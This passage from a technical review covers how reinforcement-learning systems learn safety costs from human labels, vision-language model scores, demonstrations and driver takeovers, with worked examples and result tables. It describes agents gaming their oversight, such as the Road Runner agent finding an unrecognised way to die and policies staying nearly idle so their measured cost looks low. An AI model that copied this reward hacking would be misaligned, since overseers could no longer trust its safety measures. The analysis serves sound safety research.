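Suppose a robot passes through a harmless doorway to a staircase once in each of 7 unsafe segments and 3 safe ones. The doorway gets a safety probability of 0.3, so each pass has a cost of 1, although nothing unsafe happens there. With 4 unsafe segments and 6 safe ones, the probability would be 0.6 and the cost would be 0. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct labels, the total overestimate of cost equals the policy's expected number of visits to harmless places that are wrongly assigned a cost. Only single-step segments are certain to remove this overestimate.

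The cost estimate can also stay too high, because once the policy avoids the doorway, it stops producing the safe recordings that would correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason their policies became too cautious when the program kept only recent labels. Raising the cost budget to compensate improved the reward on one task. But the right increase depends on the size of the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance, and too large an increase breaks the guarantee.

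### Choosing what to show the evaluator

To save the evaluator's time, RLSF requests labels only for episodes that contain at least a set number of new states. It multiplies the numbers that describe each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a short binary code. Similar states tend to share a code, and a state counts as new if its code has never come up before. Requests become rarer as the policy stops reaching new states. In one comparison, this method outperformed random and uncertainty-based selection with about 1,950 requests to their 2,000.

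Novelty depends on which states the policy has visited, so a state stops being novel even if the evaluator mislabelled it. The evaluator then labels it again only if it appears in an episode that is novel for another reason.

### Results with a scripted evaluator

The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the simulator's known cost. In the Circle tasks, a robot drives around a ring without crossing two boundaries, and the cost budget is zero. In the Goal tasks, it avoids obstacles with a budget of 40.

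| Task | Steps per label | Episodes shown | Unsafe behaviour: known cost | Unsafe behaviour: RLSF | Reward: known cost | Reward: RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps | 45.26 | 36.42 |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 0.84% of steps | 0.54% of steps | 14.34 | 9.37 |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | cost of 34.19 | cost of 35.08 | 26.16 | 24.65 |
| Car Goal | 1 | about 3,870 | cost of 41.67 | cost of 41.25 | 27.37 | 24.28 |

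The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage, because it sets the average of six runs against the best run with the known cost. Chirra and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot on the cost learned from the simple Point robot, without new labels. It was about as safe as one trained on the true cost, but got somewhat less reward.

However, a script generated all of this feedback from the simulator's true cost. The experiments therefore test whether a classifier can recover a cost from perfect labels, but not whether people could supply such labels. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and recommend tests with real people.

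The number of labels is another obstacle. RLSF's main attraction is that one label can cover a whole episode, but its experiments used one-step segments in the Goal, Push and Driver tasks. Contact with the small obstacles in Goal and Push is too brief to locate from a label on a longer segment. In Driver, a set of simulated highway scenarios, the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. At one label per step, 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps in Point Goal come to almost 8 million labels. A person taking 0.8 seconds per label would need 73 days without a break. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) calls step-by-step annotation of existing recordings intractable at scale and proposes inferring the step costs from a single stop label per episode.

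### Random and systematic mistakes

RLSF's guarantee that the true cost can't exceed the learned cost depends on correct labels. If the labels are correct, no segment marked safe contains an unsafe state, so $g = 0$ for every unsafe state. Then $p^* = 0$, and the classifier always assigns a cost to those states.

Suppose each segment is one step long and the evaluator overlooks a particular hazard with probability $m$ each time it appears. After many labels, the share of safe labels for that hazard approaches $m$, and so does $p^*$. In the tabular case, where each state has its own estimate, the hazard still has a cost if $m$ is below one half, but not if $m$ is above it.

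Random labelling mistakes therefore matter less as the number of labels grows. With $m = 0.2$, a hazard seen once has a 20% chance of being recorded as safe, and one seen ten times has a 3.3% chance. With $m = 0.6$, extra labels raise that chance, from 83% after ten labels to 98% after a hundred. The cut-off at one half also means that a hazard the evaluator sometimes notices can be left out of the measured cost entirely. If the policy meets this hazard 30 times per episode, the measured cost omits all 30 violations, although the evaluator would have noticed about 12.

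A low overall error rate doesn't rule out that the evaluator misses every collision of one kind. Suppose that 95 of every 100 collisions in the recordings are with walls and 5 are with glass doors, and that the evaluator detects all the walls but none of the glass doors. The labels mark 95% of collisions as unsafe, but the learned cost of hitting a glass door is zero. If the quickest route goes through a glass door, training will favour that route.

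Random false alarms do more harm on long segments. Suppose 40% of the segments containing a particular safe state also contain something unsafe. With perfect labels, the state's safety probability is 0.6 and the classifier assigns it no cost. If the evaluator raises a false alarm on 20% of the safe segments, the share marked unsafe rises to $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. The safety probability then falls to 0.48, and the classifier assigns the state a cost however many labels it is trained on.

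The guarantee also needs labelled recordings of every state, which is impossible in a large task. For a state that never appeared in a labelled recording, $g$ and $b$ are both zero and the formula gives no value, so the neural network has to generalise from similar states. Even with scripted labels, the true cost can end up well below the budget or above it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reran RLSF with a budget of 25 and reported an average true cost of 1.6 on one Circle task and 33.8 on another. Some of the error may come from the Lagrangian method, which can exceed the budget even with the exact cost.

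Low and colleagues also tested their own method with random label errors, using 1,000 labelled episodes per run. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average cost was 18.0 with clean labels, 33.9 with 5% of labels flipped, 27.3 with 10% and 49.0 with 20%, against a limit of 25. The other three tasks stayed within the limit up to 10%, sometimes with a much lower reward. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which seems too generous for Hopper, though the Hopper results varied widely between runs. Error rates far below one half can evidently do damage when labels are limited and a network has to generalise from them. The study did not test systematic errors.

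### SABRE and the perfect labeller

A stronger guarantee is possible if the labels are perfect. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that never takes an unsafe action, even during training. It starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that conflicts with a label. The system may take an action only if every remaining candidate permits it, or if the action follows a policy already known to be safe, such as standing still. SABRE sends the system towards states where the candidates disagree and obtains labels between episodes.

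Suppose a cleaning robot's candidate rules all have the form "moving forward is safe if the stairs are at least $x$ centimetres away", and the true value of $x$ is 25. An evaluator has marked moving forward as safe at 50 cm and unsafe at 10 cm. The robot may stop at 30 cm and later ask whether moving forward from there is safe, but it won't try the move until it has the answer.

The proof requires that the true rule is among the candidates, that a safe policy is known at the start, and that the evaluator's labels are always correct. A single wrong label can invalidate the guarantee. If the evaluator wrongly marks moving forward at 20 cm as safe, SABRE discards every $x$ above 20, including the true one. The robot may then drive forward at 20 cm, and SABRE will never request another label for that distance because all the remaining candidates classify the move as safe. RLSF has a weaker guarantee,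 but later labels can outweigh a wrong one.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with five steps per episode. SABRE took no unsafe actions over 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The result confirms the theorem but doesn't test its least realistic assumption, that labels are error-free, because the simulation supplied perfect labels.

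*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) replaces the labeller with a simulator. The program accepts an action only if it can find a way back to the previous state, on the assumption that unsafe states are impossible to leave. In a test with 300,000 simulated episodes, it never accepted an unsafe state, though it rejected many safe ones. The check needs a good simulator, and it can miss harms that a robot can easily move away from afterwards, such as brushing against a person.

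### Human overseers in *Trial without Error*

People already did this kind of labelling in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), where two of the researchers oversaw agents learning Atari video games. For about the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. The system penalised blocked actions through the reward rather than through a separate cost budget.

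In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented all of these simple catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed to stop the agent from dying at the right moment to repeat the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a modest number of wrong labels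 had probably caused most of the failure.

They also estimated how much human time such oversight takes:

$$\text{time} = \text{time per label} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds per observation and a catastrophe occurred about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred only about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Labelling therefore takes longer as a policy becomes safer, which makes it harder to recheck the cost signal late in training.

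Overseeing robots has not become much less work since. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems that learn from human intervention generally still need an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction.

### Recent studies with human labellers

Low and colleagues tested their method on a small scale with a real annotator. They train a network to predict the probability that an episode has not yet become unacceptable. Each step's cost is the drop in the logarithm of that probability. If the policy should be acceptable at least 90% of the time, the budget is $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105. People can then judge an episode as a whole without knowing the cost function or its limit.

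The annotator watched HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. The researchers switched off the ordinary reward, so the runner learned only from the labels. With 100 labelled episodes per run, it stayed upright in 66.7% of test episodes, compared with 50.0% for RLSF. Each figure averages only three runs, and results varied between runs by about as much as the two methods differed. The annotator also judged the test episodes, without knowing which method had produced them. This prevents favouritism, but an annotator who overlooked some kind of fall in training would probably overlook it in the test too.

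People may find it easier to say which of two recordings is worse than to say whether one is acceptable. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that a ranking doesn't determine the size of the cost. Three episodes with costs of 1, 2 and 3 are ranked the same way as three with costs of 20, 40 and 60, but only the first three have an average cost below a budget of 25.

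*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to build a warning system for a small drone. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The system stores the last state of each stopped flight and warns when the drone comes within a certain distance of one of these states.

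If a future error state comes from the same distribution as the $N$ recorded ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all $N+1$ states are ordered by distance to their nearest neighbour. The designers can therefore set that distance so that it misses at most a given fraction of future errors, on average. The smallest fraction they can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, or about 3.8% with 25 recorded errors. In tests with the human labels, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen fraction.

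The guarantee covers errors like those the person flagged, made by the same policy they watched. In a simulated room with pillars, Feldman and colleagues aimed for a miss rate of 5%. The actual rate stayed close to that when the data included collisions from both halves of the room, even in unequal numbers. When all the data came from one half, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started in the other half.

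Changing the policy caused a similar failure. The original controller crashed in 52% of simulated flights. When Feldman and colleagues made it avoid the region that the system had learned to classify as unsafe, it still crashed in 32%, mostly at the corners of obstacles, just outside that region. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes a policy away from places where the learned cost is high, so constrained training could move violations in the same way. Crashes fell to 14% when they instead left the controller alone until a warning and then steered towards a previously safe flight. They also report improved safety in tests that included 30 real flights.

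### Constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning needs no unsafe labels, because it infers the constraint from the behaviour of an expert who respects it. If an expert drives around a courtyard when the way across is shorter, something in the courtyard must be off limits. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) treats the reward as known and defines a cost function as feasible if the expert's policy would be optimal under it. Many cost functions fit the same demonstrations, so Yue and colleagues try to recover the whole feasible set. The demonstrations don't reveal hazards on routes longer than the expert's, since the expert had no reason to take those routes anyway. The method also requires separating the task from safety in advance, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes.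 In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), a person demonstrated one of the Safety-Gymnasium Goal tasks with zero cost, but the best of the learned policies still had an average cost of 34.22, compared with 49.15 for a policy trained on reward alone.

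## Vision-language models scoring camera images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and can score a picture against a description such as "the robot is about to hit a wall". It could label every frame of a recording, which would take a human labeller far too long. Researchers have tried this on simulated cars and on robots, including some that run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A score can be good at detecting a collision that is under way but bad at warning of one that is about to happen, or the reverse.

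### SafeVLA and its simulated hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA with the Lagrangian method. The robot acts on camera images as it moves through simulated homes and fetches objects, but the cost comes from the simulator. It covers five kinds of unsafe event:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a confined space.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it interacts with something hazardous, such as an active stovetop or exposed wiring.
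- **Blind spots:** it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but no longer sees.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages fragile items near the object it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it causes a precariously placed object to fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table, even if it never touches the object.

Corner and equipment violations depend on a single state and action, and each adds 1 to the cost at that step. The other events span several steps and add 1 at the last one. If the robot nudges a table at step 100 and the knife falls at step 130, the cost is added at step 130, and the learning algorithm has to attribute it to the right earlier action. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

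A camera alone would miss many of these hazards. The obstacle in a blind-spot collision is by definition outside the current image, so a program would need a record of what the robot had seen and a way to detect contact. A knife that falls behind the robot is also out of view, and a visible stovetop may look the same hot or cold. The simulator stores all of these facts, but in a real home the program would need several sensors and an inventory of the hazards.

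With this cost, the constrained policy's average costs over three kinds of task summed to 10.3, about 84% lower than the 62.8 for FLaRe, a robot policy tuned with reinforcement learning for task performance alone. Its success rate was also slightly higher on each kind of task. This is good evidence that constrained training works on a large VLA when the cost is exact, but it doesn't show where a real robot would get the cost.

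### How ShieldVLA turns pictures into a safety margin

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace most of the simulator's information with a VLM's answers to written questions. They use Qwen3-VL-8B, a freely available model, and don't train it further. For the simpler navigation tasks, the method works as follows:

1. The starting policy records some episodes, each of which gets one label for whether anything unsafe happened in it.
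2. The VLM scores every frame from 0 to 1 on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards it (4), whether the two are touching (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden (2) and how little room there is to manoeuvre (3).
3. The program multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them up, which gives a severity $\rho$ between 0 and 19.
4. A logistic regression uses the episode labels to convert severity into a probability that the frame is unsafe.
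5. A second network, the safety critic, learns from these results whether the robot can still stay safe.
6. The critic's estimate decides whether training improves the policy's reward or its safety at that frame.

Tayal and Nambi prefer separate questions to a single safety rating from 1 to 10, because a single rating mixes several kinds of danger. The prompt also describes what particular scores look like, so that 0.6 means about the same thing in different scenes. Developers who use a model to grade text against written safety rules similarly split the verdict into parts.

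The logistic regression has two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\rho)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}},\qquad \ell=-(a\rho+b).$$

The safety margin $\ell$ is positive when the frame is more likely safe than unsafe. Suppose the VLM scores a frame 0.6 for closeness, 0.6 for heading, 0.3 for contact, 0 for hidden obstacles and 0.3 for lack of room. The severity is $3.0+2.4+1.5+0+0.9=7.8$. With made-up values of $a=0.5$ and $b=-4.5$, the frame has a 35% probability of being unsafe and a margin of 0.6. A frame with a severity of 13.8 would have a 92% probability of being unsafe and a margin of −2.4.

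Every frame inherits its episode's label, so harmless frames in an unsafe episode are labeled unsafe, as happened in RLSF's long segments. A regression with one input can average out some of these errors, but it can't identify the mislabeled frames.

The fitted slope $a$ also corrects for a reversed scale. The prompt for Dubins-VL, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, uses 0 for an obstacle that fills the frame and 1 for no obstacle. The prompt for TurtleBot-Nav, a simulated wheeled robot, uses the opposite scale. A program that treated a higher sum as more dangerous in both tasks would penalise safe driving on Dubins-VL, but the regression can correct for this by making $a$ negative there.

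### The critic and the gate

The margin describes one frame. A robot travelling fast towards a wall can be in a frame that looks safe and still be unable to stop. The critic is meant to detect this. It draws on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that finds the states from which some course of action keeps the system safe indefinitely. At each step the critic learns towards the target

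$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\ell+\gamma\,\min(\ell,\;Q_{\text{next}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the critic's own estimate for the next frame and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose the current margin is 2, the next estimate is −1 and $\gamma=0.95$. The target is $0.1-0.95=-0.85$, so the current frame counts as unsafe although it looks fine. Repeating this update carries the danger backwards from the collision, so the critic can provide early warning even when the VLM recognises danger only at the last moment. On robots with continuous actions, the program calculates $Q_{\text{next}}$ from the current policy's own next action, so the estimate depends on how that policy would behave.

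At each frame, the policy learns only from the reward if the critic's estimate is above a small threshold. Otherwise it learns only to raise the estimate. This gate replaces the usual Lagrangian penalty, which applies at every step. A multiplier still scales the safety update, and rises when the average cost per episode exceeds a budget. The finished policy runs without the VLM, the critic or the gate.

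### ShieldVLA against a plain collision signal

To find out what the VLM contributes, Tayal and Nambi replaced its margin with a plain signal of +1 when the robot is safe and −5 when it collides, and kept the critic and gate the same. Success means reaching the goal without any violation, and cost is the average total per episode. The budgets come from the paper's list of training settings.

| Environment | Budget | Collision signal: success | Collision signal: cost | VLM score: success | VLM score: cost |
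|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 3.0 | 0.31 | 2.80 | 0.54 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 2.32 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 8.67 | 0.60 | 7.14 | 0.49 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 3.50 |

The two Safety-CHORES environments use SafeVLA's simulated homes, and in Franka-Reach a robot arm has to reach past a cylinder. The VLM score was better on both measures only on Safety-CHORES Nav, and only slightly. On TurtleBot-Nav it raised success from 0.31 to 0.54 but more than doubled the cost. Successful episodes have no cost, so all of it comes from the failures, which averaged 15 unsafe steps each with the VLM score and about 4 with the collision signal.

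Tayal and Nambi read the results as favouring the VLM score, because the plain signal made the robot too cautious to finish its task. This is fair if success matters most, but the plain signal looks better for a designer who has committed to staying within a budget. Robots trained with the plain signal met the budget in all four environments, while those trained with the VLM score exceeded it on TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach. Part of the overshoot on TurtleBot-Nav may come from episode length, since episodes could last 400 steps in the tests but only 100 in training.

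On Dubins-VL, the researchers also trained the critic on the true distance to the nearest obstacle. It succeeded in 38% of episodes with a cost of 1.13, compared with 32% and a cost of 1.3 when trained on VLM scores. Using images therefore made the results only slightly worse, but the images in this environment are simple, showing a few circles from directly above. The paper's text describes ShieldVLA as "achieving zero cost" here, which contradicts the 1.3 in its table. A separate test of gate thresholds includes a cost of 0.08 at a nearby setting, so the zero may come from another run.

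The discrepancy affects the headline result, a 57% average reduction in cost compared with SafeVLA's method. Averaging the reductions in the five environments gives 57% only if the Dubins-VL cost is zero. With the table's value of 1.3, the average is 47%.

### How well the VLM ranks frames

Tayal and Nambi also tested the scores directly by measuring their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous frame gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On difficult TurtleBot-Nav frames from before contact, scores from the five questions had an AUC of 0.512. Adding two questions that a larger VLM had proposed, about the obstacle's edge and its overlap with the robot, raised this to 0.608. On Safety-CHORES Nav, the AUC over all frames was 0.548.

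These rankings are very weak, yet the policy trained on them did much better than the unconstrained policy, which succeeded in 30% of TurtleBot-Nav episodes at a cost of 22.2. A smaller VLM with 2 billion parameters gave every question the same score on a given frame, and its AUC was 0.500 with five questions and 0.550 with seven. The policy trained on its scores still succeeded in 56% of episodes at a cost of 7.59, close to the larger model's 54% and 6.90. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the critic, the gate and the multiplier rather than from the information in the VLM's scores. Consistent with this, replacing the gate with a Lagrangian-style penalty while keeping the same critic and scores reduced success to 33%.

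The prompt for the simulated homes begins with a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, but the program also uses this prompt to score safe frames. The prompt also includes a question about whether the robot hit something it had seen earlier, which the VLM can't determine because it receives only one frame at a time.

All five environments were simulated, and on TurtleBot-Nav the simulator's contact sensor supplied the safety labels. A person could provide these labels on a real robot, but Tayal and Nambi expect that the scores would also need to be recalibrated and the gate's threshold retuned.

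### CLIP scores in simulated driving

In *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether CLIP, an older and simpler VLM that OpenAI released in 2021, could warn of collisions without any labels. CLIP measures how closely a picture matches a sentence. For each simulator, they wrote four descriptions of good driving and four of danger, including "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". An image's average match with each group gives its safe-driving score and its danger score.

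VLM-Safe-RL adds a vision-language model's safe-driving and danger scores to PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The safe-driving score adds a small bonus to the reward, and a confidence gate makes the bonus larger when the two scores are further apart. The average danger score is used to update the multiplier. The cost itself still comes from the simulator. The policy receives the car's surroundings as a list of numbers, not as images.

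The main tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a cost budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100. On the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, adding the CLIP scores reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. On the easy setting, it raised the rate from 14.0% to 32.7%. On the medium setting, the rate hardly changed, going from 26.0% to 28.0%.

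The improvement on the hard setting is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Across ten training runs per method, the 95% interval for the reduction in catastrophe rate is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. Repeating four of those runs with the same settings changed the catastrophe rate by 11.5 points. Less active driving may also explain some of the reduction. With the CLIP scores, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without them.

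Little evidence suggests that CLIP's judgement of the scene caused the improvement. In sample videos of the hard setting, the confidence gate was almost fully open on most frames, so confidence had little effect on how the bonus varied between frames. The exact wording of the descriptions didn't matter much either. With only the descriptions "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", the catastrophe rate was 22.2% on the hard setting and 26.0% on the easy one.

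### Why an average can't give a warning

The danger score had even less influence through the multiplier. The ordinary update uses the difference between the measured cost $J_c$ and the budget $d$. VLM-Safe-RL uses

$$(J_c-d)+\eta\,(\bar v-0.5),$$

where $\bar v$ is the danger score averaged over all the episodes of a training round and $\eta$ is its weight. If training settles with the multiplier above zero, this expression must equal zero, which gives

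$$J_c=d+\eta\,(0.5-\bar v).$$

The score therefore acts as a change to the budget. With the paper's weight of 0.01 and an average score of 0.624, it lowers the budget from 25 to 24.9988. Tetteh and Fleming checked 8,572 updates in 189 training runs and found that the score never reversed the direction indicated by the measured cost. Replaying the updates without the score changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036.

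The average discards the order of events, so a larger weight or a better score wouldn't add a warning. If a danger score equals 1 for the ten steps before a collision in one episode and for the ten steps after a collision in another, both episodes average 0.01 over 1,000 steps. The multiplier receives the same number in both cases, although only the first score would have given the car time to brake.

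Even a perfect collision detector would only shift the budget. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, its average would be $J_c/1000$. If the designer raised the weight to 10, training would settle where

$$(J_c-25)+10\left(\frac{J_c}{1000}-0.5\right)=0,$$

which gives a cost of 29.7. The perfect detector would thus loosen the budget, because the share of unsafe steps is far below the reference level of 0.5. To use a warning, a learning algorithm has to receive it at the step where it occurs, as ShieldVLA's critic does.

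### Whether CLIP detects or anticipates contact

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether the scores gave early warning of contact on a simulated racing track with walls and barriers. For steps without contact, they checked whether a score was higher when contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds of driving). They tested the safe-driving score, the danger score, the difference between them and the confidence gate on two policies, both as raw values and relative to the rest of the episode. All 96 AUCs were between 0.149 and 0.497, so no score rose before contact. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted contact better, with AUCs from 0.512 to 0.614.

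A score with an AUC well below 0.5 still contains information. The safe-driving score fell before collisions, as it should, but the danger score also fell when it should have risen, possibly because frames near barriers match any sentence about a racing car less well. Much of the pattern also comes from differences between episodes. After adjusting for these, the reversed AUC of the safe-driving score was between 0.535 and 0.678, at best slightly above that of the step count. The danger score's correlation with cost was almost the same 10 steps after a violation as 20 steps before it, so the score doesn't indicate when contact will happen.

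The confidence gate was better at detecting contact already under way. With its original settings, it ranked frames backwards, with AUCs of 0.13 and 0.34 on two versions of the track. Tetteh and Fleming then adjusted its centre and scale to the typical spread of the scores, without using labels, and the AUCs rose to 0.82 and 0.78. They used the same frames for the adjustment and the test, so the adjusted AUCs are probably too high.

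Even this AUC is too low for a usable cost signal when contact is rare. On the version of the track with an AUC of 0.82, only 83 of 25,000 frames showed contact, or about 3.3 per episode. At a threshold of 0.2, the gate caught 99% of them, but fewer than 2% of the frames it flagged showed real contact. It must therefore have flagged at least 4,100 frames, or 164 per episode. If the number of flagged frames were used as the cost, a policy with a true cost of 3.3 would appear to have a cost more than six times a budget of 25, and the multiplier would penalize it almost entirely for false alarms.

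### Low cost from a car that hardly moves

The racing task also shows that a low cost can mislead even when it is measured exactly. The track has seven stages, and in 1,000 test episodes no policy completed any of them. Tetteh and Fleming compared the average cost of six methods with the average distance their cars travelled and found a correlation of 0.978. Plain PPO went furthest, at 5.69 distance units, with an average cost of 342. VLM-Safe-RL with the adjusted gate had a cost of 15.7, well under the budget of 25, but mostly because its car travelled only 2.31 units and barely left the start.

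The correlation overstates how closely cost follows distance, because it uses only six averages and two methods account for most of it. With the other four methods, the car travelled between 1.91 and 2.31 units on average, yet average costs ranged from 15.7 to 38.9. Across individual episodes, the correlation was only 0.382. Some policies may have avoided barriers better than others, but showing this would require a car that gets round the track.

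The logged reward and cost did not show the lack of progress. One version of the method without the confidence gate had a high reward of about 63.8, of which 63.5 came from the CLIP bonus, and a cost not far above the budget. Policies can also become inactive for other reasons, such as being penalised each time a human driver takes over. Reporting distance or task completion alongside the cost makes inactivity easy to notice.

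### Contact predicted from planned actions

ShieldVLA and VLM-Safe-RL score images of what has already happened, whereas *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts contact from the robot's next planned movements. It trains a VLA for a robot arm inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the arm made a given movement, so the arm can't hit anything real during this training.

The policy proposes eight small movements at a time. A network called the safety head takes the world model's internal description of the scene and the proposed movements, and predicts the probability of contact at each of the eight steps. The cost of a practice run is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost below 0.2. This limit allows a short collision. If the safety head predicts a contact probability of 1 for three steps and 0 for the rest, the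 cost is $3/16\approx 0.19$, which is within the limit.

Unlike CLIP, the safety head learned from labelled collisions. For each group of four tasks, it trained on 1,500 simulated episodes, half of which contained a collision. On new data its AUC ranged from 0.913 to 0.970. These scores may partly reflect contact already under way, which is easier to predict than the start of a collision. The planned movements seem to matter more than the generated video. On one task, the standard version, which used the current scene and the planned movements, completed 48% of episodes without a collision, while a version that used only predicted future scenes completed 36%.

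In simulation, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of tasks without contact, and SafeVLA's method completed 45%. But SafeDojo avoided collisions in 72.75% of episodes and SafeVLA in 71.25%, averaging the paper's results for the 16 tasks. Most of the advantage therefore came from finishing more tasks. When the obstacles stood in places that neither method had trained on, SafeDojo safely completed 49.62% of tasks and SafeVLA 49.50%.

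The results on a real arm were more impressive. Over five tasks with ten trials each, SafeDojo completed 70% of trials without touching an obstacle, compared with 36% for SafeVLA's method. WoVR, which used a world model but no safety cost, completed 66% of trials but only 22% without contact. Each method had only fifty trials, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers collected no unsafe data on the real arm, so its safety training relied entirely on what the safety head had learned from simulated collisions. Nobody measured how accurately the safety head predicted real collisions. *SafeDojo* notes that a predicted cost below the budget doesn't establish that the deployed robot satisfies the original constraint.

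### What calibration can add to a score

The evidence is against using raw CLIP scores as a cost. On the racing track, they gave no usable warning, and they had no natural threshold between safe and unsafe that a designer could have guessed. For one policy, the danger score averaged 0.626 and never fell below 0.594 across both collisions and safe driving.

Calibration can supply this line, but it can't make a score more informative. ShieldVLA's logistic regression has a single input, so it either preserves the order of the frames or reverses it entirely. A severity score with an AUC of 0.512 keeps that AUC after calibration, or drops to 0.488 if the fitted slope is negative. To rank dangerous frames more accurately, the system needs better information. ShieldVLA's extra questions helped a little. SafeDojo's safety head, which learned from labelled collisions and the planned movements, did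 much better, although the tasks were too different to compare AUCs directly.

None of these studies compared training on raw scores with training on calibrated scores while keeping everything else the same. Tetteh and Fleming came closest. Over three training runs each, their adjusted gate had an average cost of 23.7 and the original gate had 29.4. The difference could easily be chance, and the two versions also queried CLIP at different intervals.

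A calibration can also become outdated as training changes the policy. On TurtleBot-Nav, the calibration data came from the starting policy, which had a violation rate of about 41%, so the fitted relation between severity and risk may not hold for later policies. Updating the critic during training doesn't correct this, because the critic learns from the same calibrated scores. Designers would need to label some episodes from the newer policy and fit the regression again.

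## Driver takeovers as a sign of unsafe driving

When a driver supervising an automated car dislikes something it does, the driver takes control, and the car can log the moment along with the sensor data around it. The driver therefore labels the car's driving as part of the job, so nobody has to mark unsafe passages in a recording afterwards or train a model to recognise danger in images. This makes a takeover look like a ready-made cost. Each one adds 1, and the budget is the highest acceptable number per trip or per thousand kilometres.

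Takeovers don't always coincide with danger. A driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice a near miss, and another may take over out of impatience or because the car is about to miss an exit. A driver may also react too late to real danger. The total cost in the log is then correct, but the event is recorded at the wrong moment, so the training algorithm may penalise the wrong action.

Suppose a car creates 40 dangerous situations in 10,000 km. Its driver takes over in 30 of them and also takes over 10 times without need. The measured cost is 40, which equals the true cost, although 20 of the records are wrong. A year later, the same driver trusts the car more, takes over in only 20 dangerous situations and takes over without need only 4 times. The measured cost falls to 24, within a budget of 25, although the car is as dangerous as before.

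Once a driver has taken over and braked, nobody can observe whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later. Researchers therefore can't calculate the rate of unnecessary takeovers from the logs alone.

### Learning with a person at the wheel

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator while a person supervised it with hands on a steering wheel. Their method, HACO, uses neither a reward nor a collision signal from the simulator. It learns from the person as follows:

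1. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the person either lets it through or overrides it.
2. During a takeover, the program stores both the policy's action and the person's. A value function, which estimates how good an action is in the long run, learns to rate the person's action higher.
3. At the first step of the takeover, the program also charges the policy a cost.
4. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high value and a low expected total of future takeover costs, while keeping some variety in what it tries.

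The cost depends on how far the policy's action $a_n$ points away from the person's action $a_h$:

$$C = 1-\frac{a_n^{\mathsf T}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

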